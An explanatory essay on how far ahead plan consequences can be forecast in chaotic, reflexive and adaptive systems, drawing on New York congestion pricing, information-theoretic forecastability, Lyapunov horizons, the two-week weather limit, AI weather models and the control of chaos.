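# How far ahead a plan's consequences can be checked in chaotic, reflexive and adaptive systems

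## What checking a plan requires and what a predictability horizon is

Checking a plan means predicting what will happen if someone carries it out, then judging whether that outcome is acceptable. Such predictions tend to hold for a while and then fail. How long they hold depends on the system the plan acts on. Predictions of daily weather hold for a week or two, and predictions of eclipses for many centuries. Meteorologists, economists, ecologists and computer scientists have each studied these limits and worked out ways to act sensibly despite them. The limits also matter in debates about artificial intelligence, where people ask how they could review the plans of a system that plans better than they do.

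Road pricing is one example. Since January 2025 New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in the daytime. Some of those streets belong to the National Highway System, so the Federal Highway Administration had to approve the plan, and US environmental rules specify what the agency must compare. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs the city's transit and receives the toll revenue. Its *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Final Environmental Assessment* (2023) uses a "No Action" alternative as the baseline. Under No Action, New York would not charge the toll but would go ahead with its other policies, such as new bus lanes and a cap on licences for ride-hailing cars.

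The sponsors wanted at least 10% fewer vehicles entering the zone each day and at least 5% fewer miles driven inside it, both relative to No Action. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024) projected that the $9 toll would cut vehicles by 13.4% and miles by 6.4%, and that the $15 toll due in 2031 would cut vehicles by 17.3%.

Each of these percentages is the difference between two conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if somebody takes a stated action, here charging the toll or not charging it. The number of cars entering Manhattan also depends on the economy and on how many people work from home. A forecaster can be badly wrong about these factors and still be right about the toll's effect, provided the mistake affects both forecasts equally. Only one of the two futures happens, so what would have happened in the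 other can only be estimated.

This caused difficulty within a week of the launch. An average of about 539,000 vehicles a day entered the zone on the first five weekdays. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling Week One Update* compared this with two estimates of traffic without the toll. October counts from the three previous years gave 642,000 vehicles a day, and adjusting for January, a quieter month, gave 583,000. Traffic had therefore fallen by 16% or 7.5%, depending on the estimate. According to slides from the US Transportation Research Board (TRB), the agency used October 2023 counts with seasonal adjustments for its first-year figures. The slides show daily reductions of 8% to 14%.

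Over the longer run, the traffic forecast held up fairly well. Vehicle entries are down 11%, according to a local news report, Tribeca Citizen's *Congestion Pricing had no effect on air quality* (2026), and the MTA put the first-year fall in miles driven at 7.1%. The drop in vehicles was smaller than the planners expected but still met the target. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013) reported a similar result for Stockholm's charge in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*. They compared forecasts with outcomes for bottlenecks, public transport, driving in the centre and traffic on surrounding roads, and judged the forecasts good enough for the decisions based on them.

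The toll's side effects were harder to check. Planners had projected that truck detours would worsen the air near some highways outside the zone. In August 2026 the city's health department found no such increase in pollution, but researchers at Columbia University had found that pollution rose in the South Bronx (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*). Inside the zone, the department found no meaningful improvement, while a Cornell University team found significantly cleaner air. Nineteen months after the toll began, experts still disagreed about its effect on the air, even though they had measurements that a reviewer in 2024 did not.

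### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

People who hope to review plans they could not have devised themselves often have puzzles in mind. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute, because one only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a reader or a computer program can then check it line by line. In both cases, the finished work contains everything needed to check it.

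A plan's consequences have no such test. A reviewer can check the plan's arithmetic and legality, and reject it if it contradicts itself. But whether a toll cuts traffic by 13% depends on what hundreds of thousands of drivers do next year, and the reviewer can't observe that until somebody has carried out the plan. A trial provides some of the evidence earlier, but it requires carrying out part of the plan.

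The planner proposes a plan, and the reviewer decides whether it may go ahead. Either can be a person, a group or an AI system. In New York, the transport agencies were the planner and the Federal Highway Administration was the reviewer. Both had to forecast the same drivers.

### How far ahead, and compared with what

A forecast is worth having only if it beats a simpler guess. The usual benchmark is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in general, regardless of the present state. If it rains on 30% of April days in a town, the base-rate forecast for any April day there is a 30% chance of rain. The predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which no forecast made from the available information beats the base rate by a useful margin.

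The same system can therefore have a short horizon for one question and a long one for another. Nobody can forecast in January whether it will rain in London on 14 July, but anyone can forecast that July will be warmer than January. The first is an exact forecast, which concerns the course of events, and the second is a statistical forecast, which concerns averages or frequencies over many events. Reviewers of plans mostly need statistical forecasts. New York's sponsors, for example, did not need to know which cars would enter on a given Tuesday.

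Even for one toll, some effects are much easier to predict than others. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, cite a survey of economists from before the launch. In it, 90% agreed that the toll would substantially reduce congestion inside the zone, but most were uncertain about the roads just outside. Cook and colleagues then used traffic in other large US cities to estimate what New York's would have been without the toll. Speeds inside the zone were 11% higher than in this estimate. Speeds outside the zone rose too, with little sign of the slowdowns that opponents had feared.

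Researchers also differ over what a forecast has to beat. *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (2026), which studies extreme bursts in turbulent flow, defines the horizon for each event as the longest lead time at which a forecast still beats one based on the long-term distribution. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, compares forecasts with persistence, the assumption that conditions will stay as they are now. Persistence is often hard to beat a day ahead and easy to beat later, so the two benchmarks can give different horizons for the same model.

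In ecology, *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) allows the horizon to be measured against a fixed standard of quality instead of a benchmark. In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), the horizon depends on the error the user will accept, as well as the model, the starting state and the precision of the computation. A horizon of "ten days" means little unless the reader knows which quantity, benchmark and margin were used.

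### The error that no forecaster can remove

A forecast can fail either because the forecaster reasoned badly or because the available information did not determine the outcome. These causes call for different remedies, and under one common way of scoring forecasts, their contributions to the score can be separated exactly.

That score is the log loss. A forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome, and if the outcome that occurs was given probability q, the loss is −ln q, measured in nats (after the natural logarithm). The loss is 0.11 if the forecaster gave that outcome 90%, 0.69 if 50%, and 4.6 if 1%. Misplaced confidence therefore leads to a large loss, and a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by stating the true probabilities.

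Even a perfect forecaster suffers some loss, because the information leaves more than one outcome open. This part is the irreducible error. An imperfect forecaster loses something more by stating probabilities that differ from the right ones, and that extra part is the approximation error. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, writes the sum as

expected log loss = H(Y | I) + E[D(p ‖ q)]

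Here Y is the future outcome and I is the information available now. H(Y | I) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one knows I. D(p ‖ q) is the divergence of the forecast q from the true conditional distribution p, which is zero only when the two agree. A better model or more computing power can shrink the divergence, but only more information can lower the conditional entropy.

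A forecaster who knows only the base rate has an expected loss of H(Y), the uncertainty before anyone looks at the present state. The most that any forecaster can gain over the base rate at lead time h is therefore

F(h) = H(Y at time t+h) − H(Y at time t+h | information at time t)

This difference is the mutual information between the future and what is known now, which Catt (2026) calls forecastability in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*. Catt acknowledges that the identities are standard and credits the central one to DelSole's 2004 work on climate prediction.

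In an invented example, a tunnel jams on half of all mornings, and whether or not it is jammed today, there is a 90% chance that it will be in the same state tomorrow. The base-rate forecast is 50% for any morning, with a loss of 0.693. A perfect forecaster who sees today's traffic can do better, but the advantage shrinks as the lead time grows. The last column of the table is for an overconfident forecaster who gives a 99% chance, at every lead time, that the tunnel will be in the same state as today.

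| Days ahead | True chance of the same state as today | Irreducible error | Forecastability | Overconfident forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.471 | 0.222 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.638 | 0.055 | 1.555 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.687 | 0.006 | 2.061 |

One day ahead, the overconfident forecaster has an approximation error of 0.470 − 0.325 = 0.145 but still beats the base rate. Two days ahead, this forecaster does worse than someone who ignores the traffic, although a perfect forecaster would still do well. By day ten, even a perfect forecaster would hardly beat the base rate.

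The horizon depends on the forecastability column and the chosen margin, which is the smallest gain worth having. With a margin of 0.05 nats, the horizon is five days. Reducing the margin to 0.01 nats extends it only to eight days.

Nobody can predict whether the tunnel will jam on a particular morning next autumn, but the share of jammed mornings over a whole year will fall between about 42% and 58% in roughly two years out of three. If a toll reduced the long-run share from 50% to 30%, the change would usually be distinguishable from that year-to-year variation. A reviewer could therefore, in principle, have good reason to approve the toll without being able to predict any single morning.

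Forecastability falls steadily with lead time in the tunnel example, but it can also fall and then rise again. Catt calculates it for a monthly series with a strong yearly rhythm, where the forecaster sees only the current month's value. Forecastability is about 0.14 nats one month ahead, almost nothing (0.0004) at six months, and about 0.5 at twelve, because next year's value for this month resembles this year's. A forecaster who stopped at the first useless month would miss the best forecast available. New information can also fill such a gap, as when an outside indicator that tracks the series six to eight months ahead makes those months forecastable.

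Forecastability exactly equals the greatest possible gain only under log loss. The link is looser under other scores, but when forecastability is close to zero, present information barely shifts the probabilities. At 0.006 nats, the average shift from the base rate is at most about five percentage points. Forecastability also has to be estimated from records. Catt cites a companion study of more than 42,000 series in which higher estimates went with lower subsequent forecast errors for five of the six sampling frequencies, but recommends the method mainly for single series with at least 200 observations.

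A larger obstacle to checking a plan is that many plans aim to change the underlying pattern of a series. Catt warns that forecastability estimated from the old data may no longer apply after such a shift. Ten years of records from an untolled tunnel can establish its base rate without a toll. To forecast its traffic with a toll, a planner needs a model of how drivers respond, or the experience of a city that has already tried one.

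### Three kinds of system

Three kinds of system make these forecasts hard for different reasons, and one plan can run into all of them.

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially on average. In the atmosphere, for example, small errors in measuring today's weather eventually spoil the forecast.

In a reflexive system, the participants respond to forecasts, models or plans about it. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam at a tunnel, enough listeners may avoid the tunnel to make the forecast wrong.

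An adaptive system has parts that change their behaviour or inherited traits in response to what is done to them. For example, a population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic when the drug kills all but its resistant members. Drivers adapt too. Cook and colleagues found that the gain in speed inside New York's congestion-pricing zone shrank from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterwards, which is consistent with some drivers returning once they learned that the roads had cleared.

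## How small errors grow in chaotic systems

Chaotic systems are the simplest case of limited foresight, because air, planets and pinballs do not react to predictions. Scientists often know the rules governing these systems well, so the main obstacle to predicting them is error in measuring the starting state.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the present state is off by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system this error grows, on average, by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, like a debt at compound interest. If it doubles every two days, it is 32 times as large after ten days and about 1,000 times as large after twenty. In general,

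error after time t = δ e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The doubling time, (ln 2)/λ, is somewhat shorter. When errors double every two days, λ is 0.35 per day and the Lyapunov time is 2.9 days.

The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

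T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, better measurement extends it only a little. With a two-day doubling time, instruments 1,000 times as accurate add ln(1,000)/λ, or about 20 days. Adding another 20 days would require instruments a million times as accurate as the original ones. Halving λ would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system, and a forecaster can't change it without intervening in the system.

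The formula holds only while the error is small. Once the forecast differs from reality as much as two randomly chosen states do, the error stops growing.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) argued in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that small errors must grow in a system that stays within bounds but never settles into repetition. Such a system must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before. If the small difference between the two states stayed small, the system would then follow its earlier path and keep repeating itself.

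### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calculated how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified pinball machine. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them.

Two balls heading for a disk of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, strike it at points where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R. Bouncing doubles the angle, so the balls leave on paths at least 2d/R apart in angle. When they reach the next disk, a distance L away, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five.

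An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, a ball that started an atom's width away misses it. With λ = ln 5 per bounce and a tolerable error of 2 cm, the horizon formula gives T = 11.9 bounces. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

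AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as the final barrier. This overstates the principle's role, since it alone would allow the starting position of an 80-gram steel ball to be known far more precisely than an atom's width. But the conclusion hardly depends on the principle, because knowing the start ten million times as precisely would add only ten bounces.

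AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players avoid this unpredictability by mostly keeping the ball away from the disks. They catch it on a flipper and shoot it up ramps, where they can predict its path.

### When better measurement stops helping

In the pinball game, every tenfold improvement in precision lets us predict the same number of extra bounces. The same holds for the three equations that Lorenz studied in 1963, a much simplified description of a fluid heated from below. With a small enough initial error, we could predict such a system as far ahead as we liked.

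In 1969 Lorenz made a stronger claim about the atmosphere, which the physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes: storms a thousand kilometres across, the clouds inside them, and the eddies inside the clouds. Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of a storm double in about three days. Errors in clouds double faster, and errors in eddies faster still. Because these motions affect one another, errors in the small ones spread to the large ones.

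Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that can predict storms seven days ahead. Its only flaw is that it cannot represent anything smaller than the boxes of its grid. Halving the size of the boxes brings in finer detail, but errors in that detail grow twice as fast, so the gain is 3.5 days instead of seven. The next halving gains 1.75 days. The total is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

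After three halvings the model can predict 13.1 days ahead, and no number of further halvings will take it past 14.

Palmer chose the ratio of one half for illustration. If each refinement gains a fraction r of the time gained by the previous one, the total is 7/(1 − r) days. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half the size evolves in about 63% of the time, which would make the total 19 days. If errors grew no faster in small motions than in large ones, r would be 1 and the total would have no limit, as in the 1963 equations.

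Whether there is a finite limit on how far ahead a fluid's motion can be predicted depends on how its energy is spread over motions of different sizes. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether this limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The evidence that real weather has such a limit comes mainly from simulations.

### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

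*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how long weather simulations with almost identical starting states take to become as different from each other as random weather states from the same season. The simulations used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In one set of runs, the starting differences matched the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in another they were a tenth as large. Each set had ten runs for each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016.

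With realistic starting errors, the runs no longer resembled each other at all after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. Useful forecasts at the time reached nine to ten days, so reducing the starting errors tenfold would have extended them by up to five days. Halving the errors would have added about two days.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error with an equation that combines both of Lorenz's ideas:

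dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The term aε gives the exponential growth described in 1963. The constant b represents the errors that small-scale motions such as thunderstorms keep adding, however accurate the starting state. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth toward zero as the error nears its maximum.

The table shows how b affects the number of days until the error reaches half its maximum. The rates are invented, with a set so that the error doubles daily at first and b set to either zero or 0.00004 per day.

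| Starting error, as a share of the maximum | Horizon with b = 0 | Horizon with b = 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6.6 days | 6.6 days |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 days | 9.9 days |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 days | 12.6 days |
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 days | 13.8 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 days | 14.1 days |
| 0 | no limit | 14.1 days |

While the starting error is large, the small-scale motions make almost no difference, and each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 days to the forecast. Once the error is small, further improvements add almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their fit. After the starting errors were cut to a tenth of their present size, further cuts would gain perhaps hours or even minutes.

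Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, located more closely the point beyond which reducing starting errors barely extends a forecast. They took 12 real weather situations and reduced the starting errors in steps, from their present size to 0.1% of it. Perfect starting states would have extended the forecasts by four to five days, and a 90% cut in the errors achieved nearly all of that gain. At that point the main source of error also changed from large-scale winds to the heat released in clouds.

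According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), existing large-scale errors limit today's forecasts much more than the butterfly effect does. Even a severe thunderstorm that forecasters overlooked would not spoil a current forecast for the next few days.

The two-week figure is an average for large weather patterns outside the tropics. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, features smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in under three days, and those smaller than 1,000 km in under ten. The horizon also varies with the weather. To estimate it for a particular forecast, meteorologists typically run about 50 versions from slightly different starting states, as Palmer describes. If the versions stay close together, the forecast is more reliable than usual. Aid agencies use these runs to decide when to send supplies before a flood or storm. They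 choose a threshold probability in advance and act if the forecast probability exceeds it.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from the finding that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Other estimates from the 1960s ran to three weeks or more. Shen and colleagues also object that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in real weather, including the instability that produces storms in the middle latitudes. They regard the limit as an empirical regularity, comparable to Moore's law in computing, rather than a law of physics. The modern simulations do not share the 1969 model's simplifications, but they too can only show how errors grow in a model.

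In slides titled *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, George Craig and Tobias Selz estimate that ECMWF's forecasts reach about seven days, that a perfect model with today's starting errors would reach 8.5 days, and that the limit is 13 days. These figures are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues, partly because the two teams measured the error differently.

The first gap, of 1.5 days, comes from approximation error in the model. AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have already closed much of it. Gaining the remaining 4.5 days requires a more accurate starting state. New instruments would help, but Craig and Selz expect most of the gain to come from making better use of observations, because current systems effectively use only those from the last four or five days. A better forecaster could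 therefore forecast several days further ahead with existing data, but on this evidence could not forecast the weather of a particular day three weeks ahead.

### Did an AI model break the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim (2026) dispute this in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, and worked backwards from past weather.

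For a given date in 2020, researchers started from the standard reconstruction of that day's atmosphere and ran a forecast with GraphCast. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and made those changes. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and gradually extending the period to 14 days.

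They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. Ten days ahead, the error was on average 86% lower than in the ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the dates, they fitted 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill, a correlation of 0.6 with the observed pattern, for 27.5 days.

Vonich and Hakim think no starting state should be able to do this if small-scale errors really eliminate all forecast skill within two weeks. They suggest that errors in small motions may affect the large ones only weakly. Their changes to the starting state were about as large as its typical uncertainty, and on average formed a physically sensible pattern of stronger air circulation between the equator and the subtropics.

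The starting states, however, contained information about the future, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The 27.5 days of skill all fall within the 32 days that Vonich and Hakim had fitted. In the forecasts fitted to 14 days, errors resumed growing at about the normal rate once the fitted period ended. A forecast for day 24 from such a state is better seen as a ten-day forecast made on day 14. A predictability horizon is defined by how far ahead someone can forecast using only what they know at the start, so the experiment does not refute the two-week limit.

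Sensitivity to small changes also makes this kind of fitting easier. Errors in GraphCast double in about a day, so a tiny adjustment to the starting state can have a large effect weeks later. The adjustments have to be extremely fine, finer than any weather station measures. To fit more than 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to switch to higher-precision arithmetic, because ordinary precision could not represent the changes they needed.

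Some of the improvement may also have come from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim put the 732 adjusted starting states into another AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only brought the starting states closer to the truth, both models' forecasts should have improved about equally. Pangu-Weather's average error fell by at most 21%, in forecasts four days ahead, while GraphCast's fell by 62% at the same lead time. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the starting states and partly corrected for GraphCast's faults. Some of the difference between the models arises because Pangu-Weather works on a different grid and can use only part of the adjusted data.

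Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, give another reason for doubt. They tested whether AI models reproduce the fast growth of very small errors that the two-week limit depends on. They ran six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from a single date in June 2021, with starting errors a thousandth the size of today's. For comparison, they ran ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining.

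None of the AI models reproduced this fast growth in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth at all. If they were right, forecasters could extend the horizon indefinitely by reducing the starting error. GraphCast did show fast growth, but its errors were spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it was raining. Selz and Craig traced these errors to numerical noise, probably from rounding in the graphics chips. In two of the other models, the fast growth vanished when they ran the models on ordinary processors.

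Selz and Craig attribute the AI models' failure to the training data. The models learn from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times as large as those in the test, so they could not learn from them how very small errors grow. This does little harm to everyday forecasts, which start with large errors, but it is a serious problem when an AI model is used to find out whether there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

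This weakens Vonich and Hakim's argument, since GraphCast lacks the mechanism whose importance they question, but it doesn't refute it. Selz and Craig judged the AI models by their agreement with ICON, so their experiment cannot show that the real atmosphere behaves as ICON does. Vonich and Hakim compared their results with real weather, and they argue that the missing small-scale growth may not be a defect. Still, AI models in general are weak in long runs. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports year-long runs of eight models, in which those that did well up to 15 days often became unstable later. Some blew up numerically, and others stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle.

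Two experiments would help settle this. One is to run a detailed physics-based model from the adjusted starting states and see whether the forecasts still improve. The other, a stronger test, is to find equally good starting states from past observations alone and use them to forecast weather that hasn't happened yet. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no method for this. Until somebody has one, a reviewer has no reason to expect an exact weather forecast to hold beyond two weeks.

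### Chaos on other timescales

The two-week limit applies to forecasts of daily weather, and the limit differs for other chaotic systems and other kinds of question. In a light breeze, an eddy a metre across turns over in about a second, and a forecast of its detailed shape fails almost as quickly. But Lorenz later pointed to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, as a source of predictability more than a month ahead. Some models of animal populations and some interacting learning algorithms are also chaotic, each on its own timescale.

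The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but the Lyapunov time of the inner planets is about five million years. By the horizon formula, an error of one kilometre in the Earth's position would take more than 90 million years to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. A ten-year space mission lasts about two millionths of that Lyapunov time, so engineers reviewing its route can treat the planets' motions as known, even though nobody can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit a billion years from now.

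## Steering chaotic systems with small adjustments

Small deliberate pushes grow in a chaotic system just as small errors do, so it is possible to control some systems that nobody can predict far ahead. A person balancing a broomstick on one palm can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching which way it leans now and moving the hand a little. Each correction needs a forecast of only a fraction of a second, and the person updates that forecast by looking at the stick again before the errors matter.

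This is a closed-loop plan, one whose later steps depend on what the planner observes along the way. An open-loop plan fixes all its steps in advance, so it relies on a forecast that covers its whole length.

### Holding a system on an unstable orbit

A chaotic system never settles into repetition, but it has repeating paths, called unstable periodic orbits, that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. A pinball, for example, could bounce back and forth along the straight line between two disks. In practice it soon leaves that line, because each bounce multiplies any deviation at least fivefold. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these orbits and eventually comes close to each one.

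In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to keep a chaotic system on one of its unstable periodic orbits. An operator first records the system's behaviour, identifies some of these orbits and chooses the one that gives the best performance. The operator then measures how deviations from that orbit grow from one pass to the next, and how far a small change in an adjustable setting moves the system. When the system happens to come near the orbit, the operator changes the setting just enough to bring the next pass back onto the orbit or onto a path that leads to it. At the next pass, the operator measures and corrects again. Since the operator can get all these quantities from records, the method works even when nobody knows the system's equations.

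Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, a simple model of a population that breeds once a year:

next year's x = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of the largest possible, and r is the growth rate, which a manager might adjust by changing the food supply. At r = 3.8 the population fluctuates chaotically between about 0.18 and 0.95. If it were exactly 1 − 1/r, about 0.737, it would stay there. This fixed point is the simplest of the unstable orbits.

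Near the fixed point the slope of the map, r(1 − 2x), is −1.8. A population that is 0.01 too high this year will therefore be about 0.018 too low next year and 0.03 too high the year after. Changing r also shifts next year's population, by x(1 − x) = 0.194 times the change. Together these give

next deviation ≈ −1.8 × deviation + 0.194 × change in r

The manager can make the next deviation zero by changing r by 1.8/0.194, or about 9.3, times the present deviation. If the manager may change r by at most 0.1, this works only when the deviation is below 0.1/9.3, or about 0.011. Otherwise the manager leaves r at 3.8 and waits.

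The table starts in a year when the population has wandered to 0.745, which is close enough.

| Year | Population with r = 3.8 throughout | Population with corrections | Correction to r that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.745 | 0.745 | +0.076 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.736 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.817 | 0.737 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.737 | 0.000 |

Smaller corrections mean a longer wait. If the population visited every value in its range equally often, it would come within 0.011 of the fixed point about once in 36 years. With a cap of 0.01 on the change in r, the wait would be ten times as long. No one can predict how long a particular wait will last, but the waits follow a known distribution, in which about one in twenty lasts more than three times the average. Boccaletti and colleagues also describe ways of steering a system towards the chosen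 orbit, which can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude.

Measurement errors do not build up from year to year, because each correction uses a new measurement. If the manager misjudges the population by 0.003, next year's population will be off by about 0.005, still close enough to correct. A forecaster with equally good measurements could predict the uncontrolled population for only about ten years, while the manager could hold it near 0.737 indefinitely. Errors of 0.01, however, would soon carry the population out of the range in which the rule works.

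Ott and colleagues added random noise to a simulated system and found that it stayed near the chosen point most of the time, with occasional bursts away from it. Weaker noise made the bursts rarer. After each burst, the operator has to wait for the system to return.

In 1992 the physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a variant that needs no model, even of behaviour near the desired orbit. The operator continuously pushes the system in proportion to the difference between its present value and its value one period earlier. Once the system repeats exactly, the difference is zero and the pushing stops. The operator still has to find the desired orbit's period and choose how hard to push.

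### Ribbons, rabbit hearts and a spacecraft

The first experiment, in 1990, used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. By making small changes to a single setting, physicists held the ribbon's chaotic vibration to a motion that repeated every cycle or every second cycle. They could switch between the two at will, even though they had no equations for the ribbon.

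Two of those physicists, William Ditto and Mark Spano, then joined a study of heart tissue, reported in *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel, 1992). The team kept part of a rabbit's heart alive outside the body and gave it a drug that makes the beat irregular. They could not change any property of the whole tissue quickly enough, so they altered the timing of single beats. A computer recorded the beats for 5 to 60 seconds to find the unstable orbit. When the rhythm next came close to that orbit, a small electric pulse triggered the following beat early.

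This produced a regular rhythm in 8 of 11 runs, usually a repeating pattern of three beats. Stimulating the tissue at regular intervals, at nearly the same average rate, never restored a regular rhythm and often made the irregularity worse. The irregular beating returned whenever the team switched the control off. In some runs the program lost control early on but regained it immediately. The pulses could only make beats come earlier, yet the average heart rate fell in two cases, because an unusually long gap between beats tends to lead to a very short one and the control removed both. Garfinkel's team did not show that the results apply to human patients.

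Engineers had used the same sensitivity in space several years before Ott and colleagues published their method. The spacecraft ISEE-3 observed the solar wind from an orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun. Orbits there are unstable, so a small change in speed can send a spacecraft to a very different destination. According to NASA, ISEE-3 began to leave in June 1982, and that August the agency agreed to send it to the comet Giacobini-Zinner. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* lists 37 engine manoeuvres and five flybys of the Moon, one of them 120 km above the surface. The Moon's gravity produced much of the change in course, so the detour needed little fuel. In September 1985 ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to visit a comet, passing about 8,000 km from Giacobini-Zinner.

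Those engineers did rely on long forecasts. They could plan a route many months ahead because they knew the physical laws and the bodies involved very accurately and could correct small errors on the way.

### Steering the weather in simulations

In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the world's weather with a series of small, precisely calculated changes. Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues tried part of this idea on simulations of the 1992 hurricanes Andrew and Iniki in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*. They searched for a small change in the starting temperatures that would minimise wind damage about six hours later. In the Iniki simulation, the change reduced the winds at hour six to around the speed at which damage begins, but the storm then quickly regained its strength. They called the energy required "enormous",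 although it fell by more than half when they halved the spacing of the model's grid.

They also calculated the change with full knowledge of the simulated storm. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that such experiments assume the weather is perfectly predictable, which removes the main difficulty.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a fairer test, in which one run of a model stood in for nature and the controller received only noisy measurements of it. The model was Lorenz's three equations of 1963, whose solutions circle in one of two "wings" and switch between them at irregular times. The aim was to keep the system in one wing. At regular intervals the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If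 any of them switched wings within about four circuits, the controller applied a series of small pushes to the simulated nature, based on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not.

Unexpectedly, pushes of intermediate size worked best. Without pushes, the system moves about one unit per time step. Pushes of 0.02 units kept it in one wing for the whole experiment, more than 100 circuits, in only 2 of 40 runs. Pushes of 0.05 units succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, but pushes of 0.5 units succeeded in only 21. Randomly chosen pushes were ineffective. The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits.

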